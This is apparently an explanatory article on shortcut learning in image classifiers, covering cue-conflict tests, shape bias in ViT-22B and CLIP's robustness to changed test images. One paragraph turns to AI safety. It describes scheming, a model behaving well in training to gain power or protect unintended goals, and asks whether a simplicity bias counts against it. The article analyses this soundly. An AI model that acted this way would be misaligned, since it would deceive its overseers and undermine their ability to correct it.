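# How model size and pretraining data change reliance on shortcuts

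## What a shortcut is and how reliance on it is measured

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to solve a task by using an easy cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not everywhere else. A common example is a network that learns to label photographs of cows by detecting grass, which most of them also show. The problem goes unnoticed until the network is given a cow in a different setting, such as a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave three photographs of cows to Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service. For cows on a pasture, the top labels included "cow" and "grass", each with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, the top five labels described the seaside and the absence of people, but no animal. For a third photograph, also taken by the water, the most specific animal label was "mammal".

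Three photographs are weak evidence, but Beery and colleagues also ran a large test with wildlife cameras. Each camera stays in one spot, so its background hardly changes between pictures. They trained a network on pictures from ten camera sites. It mislabelled 19.06% of new pictures from those sites and 41.04% of pictures from other sites in the same region. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered these errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at unfamiliar sites was still more than twice as high. The background therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap; lighting and camera type also differ between sites.

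*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), the standard source on the subject, defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. People also commonly use the word for the cue behind such a rule, which predicts the label in the training data but not in the wider conditions where they want the model to work. The intended cue is the one the designers meant the model to use, here the animal itself. Which cue is intended depends on the task. If the task were to classify habitats, the grass would be the intended cue and the cow would be the shortcut.

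A spurious correlation differs slightly from a shortcut because it is a property of the data, not of a model. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines it as a correlation between the label and a feature that is irrelevant to the task, and traces it to two origins. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, such as the one between cows and grass. Others come from how people collected the data, as when every picture of a waterbird happens to carry a photographer's signature and no picture of a landbird does. A better sample would remove the correlation with the signature, but not the one with grass.

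A model does not necessarily rely on the correlation. Shortcut reliance is how far a model's answers follow the shortcut when the shortcut and the intended cue point to different answers. Language models can use shortcuts, just as image classifiers can. For example, a model that has to judge whether one sentence follows from another can check how many words the two share. Geirhos and colleagues report that the language model BERT beat chance on a dataset of arguments by detecting the word "not".

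### Why ordinary accuracy hides it

Classifiers are usually tested on a random part of the data that was set aside before training. Since the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, cows tend to appear on grass in both, and recognizing grass works about as well as recognizing cows. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy task in which a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network could separate them by at least three rules: shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or position. All three rules work on test pictures with the same layout, so an ordinary test can't be used to determine which one the network learned. It had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons were moved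 to other corners.

A conflict test does what that last step did. Its examples set the shortcut and the intended cue against each other, so that each answer shows which one the model followed. Take two invented networks that tell cows from camels, where cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand:

| Photographs | Network A, correct | Network B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test, animal and background agree (980) | 942 | 958 |
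| Ordinary test, animal and background disagree (20) | 18 | 2 |
| Ordinary test, total (1,000) | 960 | 960 |
| Conflict test, all disagree (200) | 180 | 20 |

Both networks score 96% on the ordinary test. On the conflict test, A scores 90% and B scores 10%, because B relies on the background. Only 20 of the 1,000 photographs in the ordinary test provide evidence of this reliance, and B makes up for its failures on those by doing slightly better on the rest.

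Gaps this wide occur in real networks. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small convolutional network (the older standard design for image recognition, built from local filters) to name four shapes covered in four textures. After normal training on data where texture largely predicted shape, the network scored 0.894 on matched pictures and 0.056 on conflict pictures. The same design scored 0.877 and 0.812 when its training began with random textures. Choosing between the two by ordinary accuracy would have favored the one that did far worse on conflict pictures. A small transformer, a newer design that can relate distant parts of an image directly, scored 1.000 on matched pictures and 0.038 on conflict pictures.

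When there are more than two possible labels, an answer can be wrong without matching the shortcut, so a careful test counts both the correct answers and those that match the shortcut. For the transformer, 0.937 of the answers on conflict images matched the texture, so very few were wrong for another reason. Shape bias, the most commonly quoted figure in studies of vision models, is calculated from the same two counts. It is the share of answers that match the shape among those that match either the shape or the texture of a conflict image.

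The best-known conflict test uses 1,280 artificial images, each with the shape of one object and the texture of another. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives examples in which the two cues are not cleanly separated. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the texture covers the background as well as the object, so it fills more of the picture. They also argue that a model can follow a cue in a conflict test because it is conspicuous, while depending mostly on something else in normal photographs. They instead suppress one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. By this measure, a standard convolutional network relied more on shape than on texture. It kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% after they cut the images into a fine grid and shuffled the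 pieces, which destroys local shape.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) dispute that result in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, arguing that the two operations may do unequal damage. If shuffling removes more of what makes a cow recognisable, accuracy will fall further whatever the model relies on. They estimate the damage by how much closer together the categories move in a fixed set of hand-built image features, then compare blurring with a smooth warping of the image at equal damage. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from the blur, which again suggests that they rely on texture. But the comparison depends on how well this scale measures damage, and warping is not the same operation as shuffling, so the dispute remains unsettled. It also concerns what a model depends on when all cues agree. A conflict test measures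 something narrower, which cue decides the model's answer when the cues disagree, and that is when a shortcut does harm.

### Model size, data size and data diversity

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations that use adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters little by little until the network's outputs fit the training examples. Scaling up a network can mean increasing the number of parameters (model size), the number of training examples (data size), or the variety of sources and conditions the examples cover (data diversity).

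The size and diversity of a dataset are easy to confuse. A million more photographs from the same alpine pasture would add almost no diversity, while a few hundred from beaches, barns and motorways would add a lot of it and barely change the size. Waterbirds, a standard dataset, consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and 240 of its 4,795 training images show a bird on the wrong background. Ten times as much data in the same mix would contain 2,400 such exceptions, but they would still make up 5% of the images. It is not obvious in advance whether a network's reliance on the background should depend on the number of exceptions or on their share.

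Famous models tend to differ in model size, dataset size and data diversity all at once. A typical image classifier of the 2010s was trained on the roughly 1.3 million labelled photographs in ImageNet, while OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web. The largest version of CLIP also has many more parameters than such a classifier, and its training images come from a far wider range of places. Learning from captions instead of fixed labels is a fourth difference. The first three tend to increase together because a very large network is wasted on a small dataset, and the only practical way to get hundreds of millions of images is to gather them from many sources. If CLIP then recognises the cow on the beach, we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible. Finding out requires varying one quantity while holding the others fixed.

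Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude, and that systematic biases survive even in data with large "volume and variety". This claim is about which shortcuts are available in the data, and it leaves open how a larger network uses them.

Training usually has two stages. Pretraining exposes the network to broad data, and fine-tuning then continues from the resulting parameters on a narrower task. Most of the growth in scale happens in pretraining, but the shortcut is often in the fine-tuning data, and fine-tuning can undo much of what the network learned in pretraining. Park and colleagues laid textures over small photographs of everyday objects and trained two convolutional networks in two such stages. After a first stage in which the texture carried no information about the object, the networks averaged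 0.305 on conflict pictures. That average fell to 0.047 after one pass through fine-tuning data with a highly predictive texture, and to 0.000 after 48 passes. The first stage did not protect these networks from the shortcut, but the numbers do not carry over to large pretrained models because the networks were small and the shortcut was artificial.

### Representing a cue, using it, and what it costs

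A network that fails a conflict test may still have learned the intended cue, because a network can represent a cue without using it. A network represents a cue if the cue can be read from its internal activity. Researchers usually check this by freezing the network and fitting a very simple classifier to the activity of one of its layers. A network uses a cue if changing the cue changes the answer.

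Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, show that a network can learn to recognise birds and still misclassify them because it gives more weight to the background. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, it was right only 38.4% of the time. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%. Retraining just the last layer, on a small set where bird and background were independent, corrected most of this kind of failure.

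Their network was pretrained on ImageNet and may have learned about birds there. But they found something similar in networks without pretraining, using pictures that stacked an easy digit above a harder image. In two of the three datasets, the harder cue could still be decoded even from networks with 0% accuracy in the worst group.

Networks do not always represent a feature clearly when they aren't using it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built a task with an easy and a difficult cue, and could decode the difficult one reliably only when the network was using it. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy (2025) finds that shortcut learning is spread through the whole network, with shallow layers mostly encoding the spurious features and deeper layers mostly forgetting the intended ones. Scale could therefore help by improving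 the network's representation of an intended feature, such as the cow, or by increasing that feature's influence on the answer, and a conflict test alone cannot distinguish between the two.

Cues also differ in how hard they are to extract. Hermann and Lampinen measure a cue's difficulty by the simplest network that can extract it. A single layer of weighted sums could extract their easy cue. Their difficult cue required an exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), which such a layer cannot compute. The difficult cue gave the right label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy cue even when that cue was right only 80% of the time, giving up accuracy for ease.

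A spurious cue can be hard for a model to detect. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that spurious features hurt a model only when they are easier for it than the intended features. Researchers define "easy" in different ways. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) measures how much transformation a feature needs before a model can extract it. It finds that colour can be extracted at every layer of the network, while the most complex features can be extracted only at the end. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) finds that a feature's "availability" can outweigh how well the feature predicts the label. A large bright patch might well be more available than a small faint one, even if detecting it takes just as much computation.

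These differences matter for an argument in AI safety. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution", though they add that ease depends on the architecture, the data, the training objective and the optimiser together. Without that qualification, shortcuts look like evidence that training generally favours solutions that need less computation. Such a bias would count against scheming, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning. A scheming model behaves well in training in order to gain power or protect goals its developers did not intend. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith counts this extra reasoning against scheming, but he is tempted by the view that its effect is "in the noise", and he thinks it may matter more early in training, when the model is still weak. If the bias behind shortcuts also fades as models grow, it will offer the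 least reassurance about the largest models, which people worry about most.

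## Shape and texture in vision transformers up to 22 billion parameters

An ordinary photograph of an elephant shows both its outline and its skin, so a classifier can recognise the animal by either. The skin becomes a shortcut when the model also has to handle statues, silhouettes or blurred pictures, which keep the outline but not the skin's texture. Much of the evidence that larger vision models depend less on shortcuts comes from the cue-conflict test, a set of 1,280 images with mismatched shapes and textures that Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2019.

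According to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, the makers of the images used 160 photographs for shape and 48 for texture, from 16 broad categories. A style-transfer algorithm then altered a shape photograph, such as one of a cat, so that its fine-grained statistics matched those of a texture photograph, such as one of elephant skin. These photographs can form 7,680 shape-texture pairs, and the test uses a sixth of them.

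If a model names the shape in n_s images and the texture in n_t, its score is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

Suppose a network's answer matches the shape in 320 images, the texture in 480, and neither in the remaining 480. Its shape bias is 320/800, or 40%, although its answer matches the shape in only a quarter of the images.

In 2019, most vision models had a shape bias of about 20–30%, while people averaged 96%. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) gives a range of 92% to 99% for individual observers.

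### ViT-22B and its three scores

ViT-22B, a vision transformer from Google, came closer to people through increased size than any other model. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares, turns each square into a list of numbers, and passes information between all the squares over many layers. ViT-22B has 21.7 billion parameters, about 5.5 times as many as ViT-e, the largest earlier vision transformer. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues pretrained it on about 4 billion images labeled from a hierarchy of 30,000 categories, going through the whole set roughly three times (*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, 2023).

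They then fine-tuned three copies on ImageNet, one each with images 224, 384 and 560 pixels wide. The squares stay the same size, so a 224-pixel image yields 256 of them and a 560-pixel image yields 1,600. The 384-pixel copy reached a shape bias of 87%, the highest recorded for a vision model at the time.

The paper's discussion of shape bias states only the 87% figure and shows the other two in a plot. *Object Recognition on shape bias*, an unofficial online leaderboard, lists 78.0% for the 224-pixel copy, 86.4% for the 384-pixel copy and 83.8% for the 560-pixel copy. Its 86.4% is slightly below the paper's 87%, so its other two figures may also be a little off. Padlewski and Djolonga (2023) mention in a post on Google's research blog, *Scaling vision transformers to 22 billion parameters*, that performance on the wider set of tests varies with resolution, but they give no separate shape-bias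 scores.

If the leaderboard is roughly right, the choice of fine-tuning resolution moved the score by more than eight points. The three copies share their size and pretraining, so neither can explain that difference. The 87% is also the best of three results, so comparing it with a smaller model that was fine-tuned only once slightly favors ViT-22B. But eight points is far too little to explain the gap between ViT-22B and a typical model at 20–30%. The rest of that gap could come from the 22 billion parameters, the 4 billion images, or both.

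The same three copies also show that a model with more shape bias can be less robust. Jaini and colleagues list the copies' accuracy on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and blurred or noisy photographs. The 224-pixel copy had the lowest shape bias but the highest accuracy, at 0.837. The 384-pixel copy scored 0.798 and the 560-pixel copy 0.639.

### Separating size from data

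Comparing ViT-22B with ViT-e would best isolate the effect of size, because Google trained both on the same images. Djolonga and colleagues compare the two on ObjectNet, a test set that shows everyday objects at unusual angles and in unusual places, but not in their discussion of shape bias. After fine-tuning at 560 pixels, ViT-e classified 72.53% of ObjectNet images correctly and ViT-22B 76.70%. Their accuracies on ImageNet were almost equal, at 90.70% and 90.62%. So the extra parameters improved accuracy on unusual views and settings without visibly changing it on ImageNet.

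That is decent evidence for an effect of size, but ImageNet accuracy has nearly stopped rising for models this good, so two models can tie on it even if one is better at recognising objects in general. ObjectNet also doesn't set one known cue against another, so a gain there could come from weaker reliance on backgrounds or from better recognition of objects at unusual angles, such as a chair seen from below.

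The leaderboard *Object Recognition on shape bias* includes a small comparison in which only model size varies. It covers three networks trained with SimCLR, which teaches a network without labels by having it match two altered versions of the same picture. The networks are ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and versions two and four times as wide. Quadrupling the width gives roughly sixteen times as many parameters. The shape-bias scores are 38.9%, 41.7% and 40.7%, respectively, which show no trend. However, these networks are much smaller than ViT-22B and were trained only on ImageNet.

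More data alone didn't raise ResNet-50's score much either. On the leaderboard, the standard version scores 22.1%, and a version trained on 940 million images scores 28.6%. But ResNeXt-101, a larger convolutional network trained the same way on the same images, scores 49.8%. Perhaps a network needs enough capacity before a huge dataset changes which cue it relies on. One pair of networks can't establish that, especially since the two also differ in design.

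*Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) gives broader evidence that training data matters. It tests over 1,000 models and 50 people on pictures that show only fragments of an object's outline. Recognising the object requires joining the fragments into a contour, and texture doesn't help. Most models barely beat chance, and only those trained on about 5 billion images came near human performance. People also do better when the fragments have a direction, like short strokes, and this preference grew in models as their training sets grew. Training models to join contours gave them a high shape bias, which suggests that more data could raise shape bias by improving this ability. The models trained on billions of images also differ from the rest in other ways, so data size may not explain the whole improvement.

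### A bias that size left alone

Djolonga and colleagues also studied social bias and found that scale by itself left it about the same at every model size. They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels such as "attractive" and "smiling". They froze five vision transformers, from the much smaller ViT-L up to ViT-22B, and fitted a simple classifier on top of each to predict these labels. They measured bias as the departure from demographic parity, which holds when a classifier gives the positive answer equally often for each group, here women and men.

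They don't find this surprising, since an accurate model will reproduce whatever imbalance the labels contain. If people labelled more women than men as attractive, a model that predicts those labels well must also label more women as attractive. Gender still helps the model predict the test labels, which have the same imbalance, so it is not a shortcut in the sense of a cue that stops working. Training never penalises the model for using gender, whatever its size.

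Size did help with related measures. When the researchers forced each model to meet a given level of parity, the larger ones kept more of their accuracy. ViT-22B also had a smaller gap in accuracy between women and men than the smaller transformers. In their blog post, Padlewski and Djolonga write that scaling helps mitigate unfair bias, and they introduce demographic parity as the way to measure it. Their summary fits the accuracy results but omits the finding about parity itself.

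### Smaller models with equal or higher scores

Several models with a small fraction of ViT-22B's parameters match or beat its shape bias. One is CLIP, trained on captioned web images. CLIP can classify a picture by measuring how well it fits a sentence for each class. Jaini and colleagues measured a shape bias of 80% for CLIP with a single sentence per class, slightly above the leaderboard's figure for ViT-22B at 224 pixels. They describe their CLIP as the large version in one place and the base version in another, but both versions are tens of times smaller than ViT-22B.

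This 80% shape bias depends heavily on the wording of the sentences used to describe each class. CLIP's makers recommend averaging over 80 different sentences per class, which lowers the same network's shape bias to 57% and raises its accuracy on the 17 sets of altered images from 0.55 to 0.71. Either figure could therefore be cited as evidence that web data reduces reliance on texture, but the 57% comes from the more accurate procedure.

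Shape bias is just as easy to change in vision-language models, which attach a language model to an image network and answer questions in words. Researchers shifted the shape bias of one such model between 49% and 72% by changing only the prompt. This suggests that the image network passes on information about both shape and texture, and that the prompt helps determine which one the model uses to answer. A shape-bias figure for such a model therefore describes the model together with its prompt.

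The highest scores come from image generators. Jaini and colleagues turned three of them into classifiers. Two, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture with the help of a text description. To classify an image, the method adds noise to it and has the model restore it once for each class, using a prompt such as "A bad photo of a clock". It then picks the class whose restoration is closest to the original. More exactly, it picks the class y with the smallest average value of

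w_t · ‖x − x̃(x_t, y, t)‖²

Here x is the original image, x_t is the image with noise of strength t, and x̃ is the model's restoration. The weight w_t makes restorations from light noise count more than those from heavy noise. The remaining generator, Parti, produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text, and the researchers could directly compute the probability it gave the image under each prompt.

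Imagen reached a shape bias of 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%. All three are smaller than ViT-22B and trained on less data, so greater scale doesn't explain their scores. The paper acknowledges that the comparison has other weaknesses, because the generators differ from each other and from ordinary classifiers in training data, input resolution and the language model that encodes the prompt. Imagen, for example, received images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, which may remove some texture before the model processes them. But Stable Diffusion received images of 512 by 512 pixels and still scored 93%.

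Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise was responsible. Noise covers fine detail more easily than large forms, so a model that has to restore noisy pictures may learn to concentrate on large forms. Across the models in their study, those that coped better with blurred pictures tended to have a higher shape bias (a correlation of 0.59). To test the idea directly, they trained a ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier that doesn't generate images, on ImageNet pictures with the same kind of noise added. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they also added noise to the test images.

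In the table, the shape-bias figures for ViT-22B at 224 and 560 pixels are from *Object Recognition on shape bias*, and the rest are from Jaini and colleagues.

| Model | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 21% | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and test | 78% | 0.43 |
| ViT-L, trained on 14 million images | 42% | 0.73 |
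| CLIP, 80 prompts | 57% | 0.71 |
| CLIP, 1 prompt | 80% | 0.55 |
| ViT-22B, 224 pixels | 78% | 0.84 |
| ViT-22B, 384 pixels | 87% | 0.80 |
| ViT-22B, 560 pixels | 84% | 0.64 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.58 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.69 |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 |

ResNet-50 with noise and ViT-22B at 224 pixels have the same shape bias (78%), but ViT-22B is almost twice as accurate on altered images. Hiding enough texture from a network with about 25 million parameters can therefore make it match the shape bias of one with 22 billion, but doesn't make it as good at recognising objects in difficult pictures. ResNet-50's score is also somewhat artificial, since noise in the test images weakens the texture cue that the test is supposed to offer.

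The training objective also seems to matter. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) studies networks trained both to predict the right label and to model the images themselves. Shape bias rose steadily as image modelling received more weight, and the best mixtures came close to 0.7. The comparison leaves out the purely generative network because it had not been trained to assign categories, which would have made its score unreliable. Jaini and colleagues report a compatible result for two image-captioning models, which had a higher shape bias than most ordinary classifiers but a lower one than the three image generators.

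### What the ratio hides

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, by Kim and colleagues, shows why it is risky to treat a higher shape bias as weaker reliance on texture, as the discussion has so far. A model that names the right shape in 8% of the images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as a model that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Because shape bias is a ratio, it does not show that the first model can hardly recognise anything in these images.

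This problem occurs with convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. With all their labels available, they classify an average of 4% of the cue-conflict images by shape and 21% by texture. The usual procedure limits them to a few candidate classes, which raises the averages to 20% and 30%. This restriction alone more than doubles the shape bias calculated from these averages, from 16% to 40%.

Kim and colleagues also found that the shape score can rise because a network is getting worse. As they reduced the precision of ResNets' stored parameters from 32 bits per number to 2, accuracy on ImageNet fell, but the networks' preference for shape on the cue-conflict test grew. This was probably because the damage hurt the recognition of texture more than the recognition of shape. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the damaged networks relied less on shortcuts.

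The images are another weak point. Kim and colleagues had 88 people each identify shapes or textures in 100 images from the cue-conflict test and a new set of their own. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the cue-conflict images, agreement was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. People often can't tell which object a texture comes from, so they may name the shape partly because they don't recognise the texture. This casts some doubt on the human score of 96% as a target.

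Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, like clocks and hourglasses, and ten have a distinctive texture, like strawberries and brain coral. Agreement between people rose to 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. Each cue also gets its own score:

sensitivity = average of 1 / r

where r is the position of the correct label in the model's full ranking of labels. A correct label in first place counts 1, in second place 1/2, and in hundredth place 1/100. A model can score high on shape and texture at once, or low on both. Dividing one sensitivity by the sum of the two gives a preference comparable to the old ratio.

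Some familiar models score differently on the new benchmark, REFINED-BIAS. A standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.77 on the cue-conflict test but 0.49 on REFINED-BIAS, which is about an even split between texture and shape. The even split is consistent with the suppression experiments of Burgert and colleagues, though Kim and colleagues consider those experiments incomplete because they don't fully account for low-level texture cues.

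REFINED-BIAS also tests large pretrained models. Kim and colleagues used OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP trained on about 2 billion captioned images, and DINOv2, trained on 142 million images without labels. They froze the networks and fitted a linear classifier on top. On the cue-conflict test, only one of three OpenCLIP models differed significantly from an even split between shape and texture. On REFINED-BIAS, all three preferred shape, and so did the DINOv2 models. In both families, the models with higher ImageNet accuracy were more sensitive to both shape and texture.

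If this holds more widely, better models improve at recognising both shape and texture, rather than giving up texture in exchange for shape. The evidence is thin, since the tests of preference cover only three versions of each family. REFINED-BIAS also measures how well a model recognises each cue in a fairly pure form, which is slightly different from what matters for shortcuts. A model might recognise shapes perfectly well and still follow the texture when the two conflict. The cue-conflict test does measure which cue a model follows, but it uses poor stimuli, which REFINED-BIAS improves on.

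Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) avoid the ratio in another way in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures in which both pictures consist of the same 16 square pieces, arranged differently. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. The two pictures contain the same local textures, so a model can tell them apart only by how the parts fit together. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both objects correctly. With nine possible categories, random guessing would succeed on one pair in 81.

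Among the 86 models given this test, some with similar accuracy on ImageNet had very different scores. An ordinary vision transformer of size ViT-B/16 classified 76.35% of ImageNet images correctly but solved only 23.61% of the pairs. SigLIP, a model of the same size that learned to match images with text, classified 74.96% correctly and solved 77.78% of the pairs. Neither model size nor general accuracy can explain this gap. The two models differ in both training data and objective, so it is unclear which of these caused it.

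Across all 86 models, the anagram score had a correlation of 0.64 with shape bias, so shape bias accounts for about 41% of the variation in the score. A model with a high shape bias may still be poor at seeing how parts form a whole.

### Whether texture bias comes from the architecture

Some researchers argue that the texture bias of convolutional networks comes from their architecture, not their training data. This is plausible, because these networks build up their answers from small local filters and texture is a local property. If the researchers are right, adding data would do little to reduce the bias in convolutional networks, and the improvement seen in ViT-22B might come mainly from its being a transformer.

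Results for ResNet-50 are evidence against the strong version of this claim, that convolution by itself forces a network to follow texture. With the same architecture, its shape bias ranges from 21% to nearly 70%, depending on how it is trained. Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith got it to 62% in 2020 by combining six techniques and augmentations, according to Jaini and colleagues. Augmentations are random changes to the training pictures, such as different crops or colours. The leaderboard lists 69.5% for a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, in which the training pictures contain tiny changes designed to cause mistakes.

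Architecture makes some difference to shape bias. On *Object Recognition on shape bias*, four convolutional networks from the ImageNet era score 17.2% (VGG-16), 22.1% (ResNet-50), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet). AlexNet is the oldest of the four and does badly on altered images, but its shape bias is about the same as that of ViT-L, a transformer trained on 14 million images. So a transformer isn't necessarily less dependent on texture than a convolutional network.

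The cues a model relies on also depend on the subject of the images. Researchers who suppressed one cue at a time found that models for everyday photographs depend mostly on shape, models for medical images on colour, and models for satellite images more on texture. These differences are hard to explain without considering the data, but they are unsurprising if networks learn whichever cues are informative for their task.

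The evidence that architecture matters is stronger on measures other than shape bias. Doshi and colleagues examined three ways of raising a network's shape bias: training it on pictures with swapped textures, adversarial training, and keeping only the strongest activity in each layer. All three raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on performance on the anagram test. Kim and colleagues likewise found that adversarial training did not increase a network's sensitivity to shape or texture. Such methods apparently weaken the use of texture without teaching the network much about shape. The high shape bias of specially trained ResNets therefore shows that texture bias can be changed, but not that a convolutional network can learn to recognize objects by their overall shape as well as the best transformers can.

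The anagram test seems to require long-range connections. BagNet, a convolutional network that can only use small patches of the image, performs near chance on it. Doshi and colleagues then restricted which squares of the image could exchange information in DINOv2-B/14, a transformer that solves 61.11% of the pairs. Performance collapsed when each square could exchange information only with squares one or two steps away, most of all when they applied this restriction in the middle layers. Performance barely changed when they blocked only these short-range exchanges.

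They repeated the experiment on the ordinary ViT-B/16, which had solved 23.61% of the pairs. Restricting it to short-range exchanges disrupted its internal activity less than it had disrupted DINOv2's. This transformer has the same kind of long-range connections but depends on them less. The architecture allows a network to compare distant parts of an object, and training strongly influences whether it does so.

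## Why CLIP models hold up under changed images

CLIP loses much less accuracy than ordinary classifiers when the test images change. To find out why, several groups trained their own versions on datasets they controlled. These experiments separate the effects of data size and data diversity better than the shape-bias comparisons could.

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which each turn their input into a list of numbers. During training it receives a batch of web images with their captions and has to match each image to its own caption. If s_ij is the similarity between the lists for image i and caption j, the probability it gives to the correct caption is

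p_i = exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ)

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and τ sets how strongly the best match dominates. Training raises this probability for every image, and does the same for every caption choosing among the images. Researchers call this a contrastive loss, because it pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The finished model uses the same similarity scores to classify a picture against a sentence for each class.

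ImageNetV2 is a second test set for ImageNet, collected by closely following the original procedure. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) report in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* that most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2 compared with the original test set, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. Years of research on training methods had not produced such an improvement.

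### Effective robustness

Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on changed images too, so a fair comparison has to allow for how good each model was to begin with. Rohan Taori and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2020. They take many models trained on ImageNet and plot each one's accuracy on the changed images, acc_2, against its accuracy on ImageNet, acc_1. The points lie close to a curve. A function β fitted to this curve predicts acc_2 from acc_1, and the effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

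ρ(f) = acc_2(f) − β(acc_1(f))

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, 2023) trained a version of CLIP that classified 68.34% of ImageNet's test images correctly. An ImageNet-trained model with that score would get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, which has black-and-white drawings of the same categories. Their model got 44.78%, so its effective robustness was about 31 points.

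A model can therefore improve on changed images by moving along the curve or by rising above it. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on several hundred models in which changing the architecture, training algorithm or amount of data rarely lifted a model above the curve. CLIP's makers likewise found that the size and architecture of their models made no difference to effective robustness. Larger models can still do better on changed images, but their ordinary accuracy mostly predicts how much better. ViT-22B may be an exception, since it beats ViT-e on ObjectNet even though the two tie on ImageNet.

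### Five possible causes

Fang and colleagues considered five explanations for CLIP's high effective robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions used in training, the sentences used in testing, and the contrastive loss.

To test the effect of captions, the researchers needed images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of them. In this dataset, ImageNet-Captions, the text contains the class name for 94% of the images. The researchers then trained two ResNet-50 image networks, one on the captions with CLIP's method and one on the class labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.

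| Trained on | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 10% of images | 12.9 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, 60% of images | 41.2 | 33.0 | 16.7 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| Labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |
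| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |

On ImageNet, the caption-trained model's accuracy is between that of the models trained on labels for 30% and 40% of the images. The same is true on ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, but it is less accurate than both on sketches and more accurate than both on ObjectNet. So captions gave it no general advantage on changed images. Because it was trained on far fewer captions than CLIP's 400 million, Fang and colleagues also tried starting from OpenAI's already trained text network. This raised ImageNet accuracy to as much as 38.3% but did not increase effective robustness.

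A second experiment used YFCC-15M, a dataset on which CLIP does show its advantage, but removed nearly all the language. The dataset has 14.8 million Flickr photographs with English text. The researchers first trained a network on the photographs alone, using SimCLR. They then labelled each photograph whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class with that class, and discarded the text. This left 1.7 million labelled photographs for fine-tuning. The resulting classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the changed test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions.

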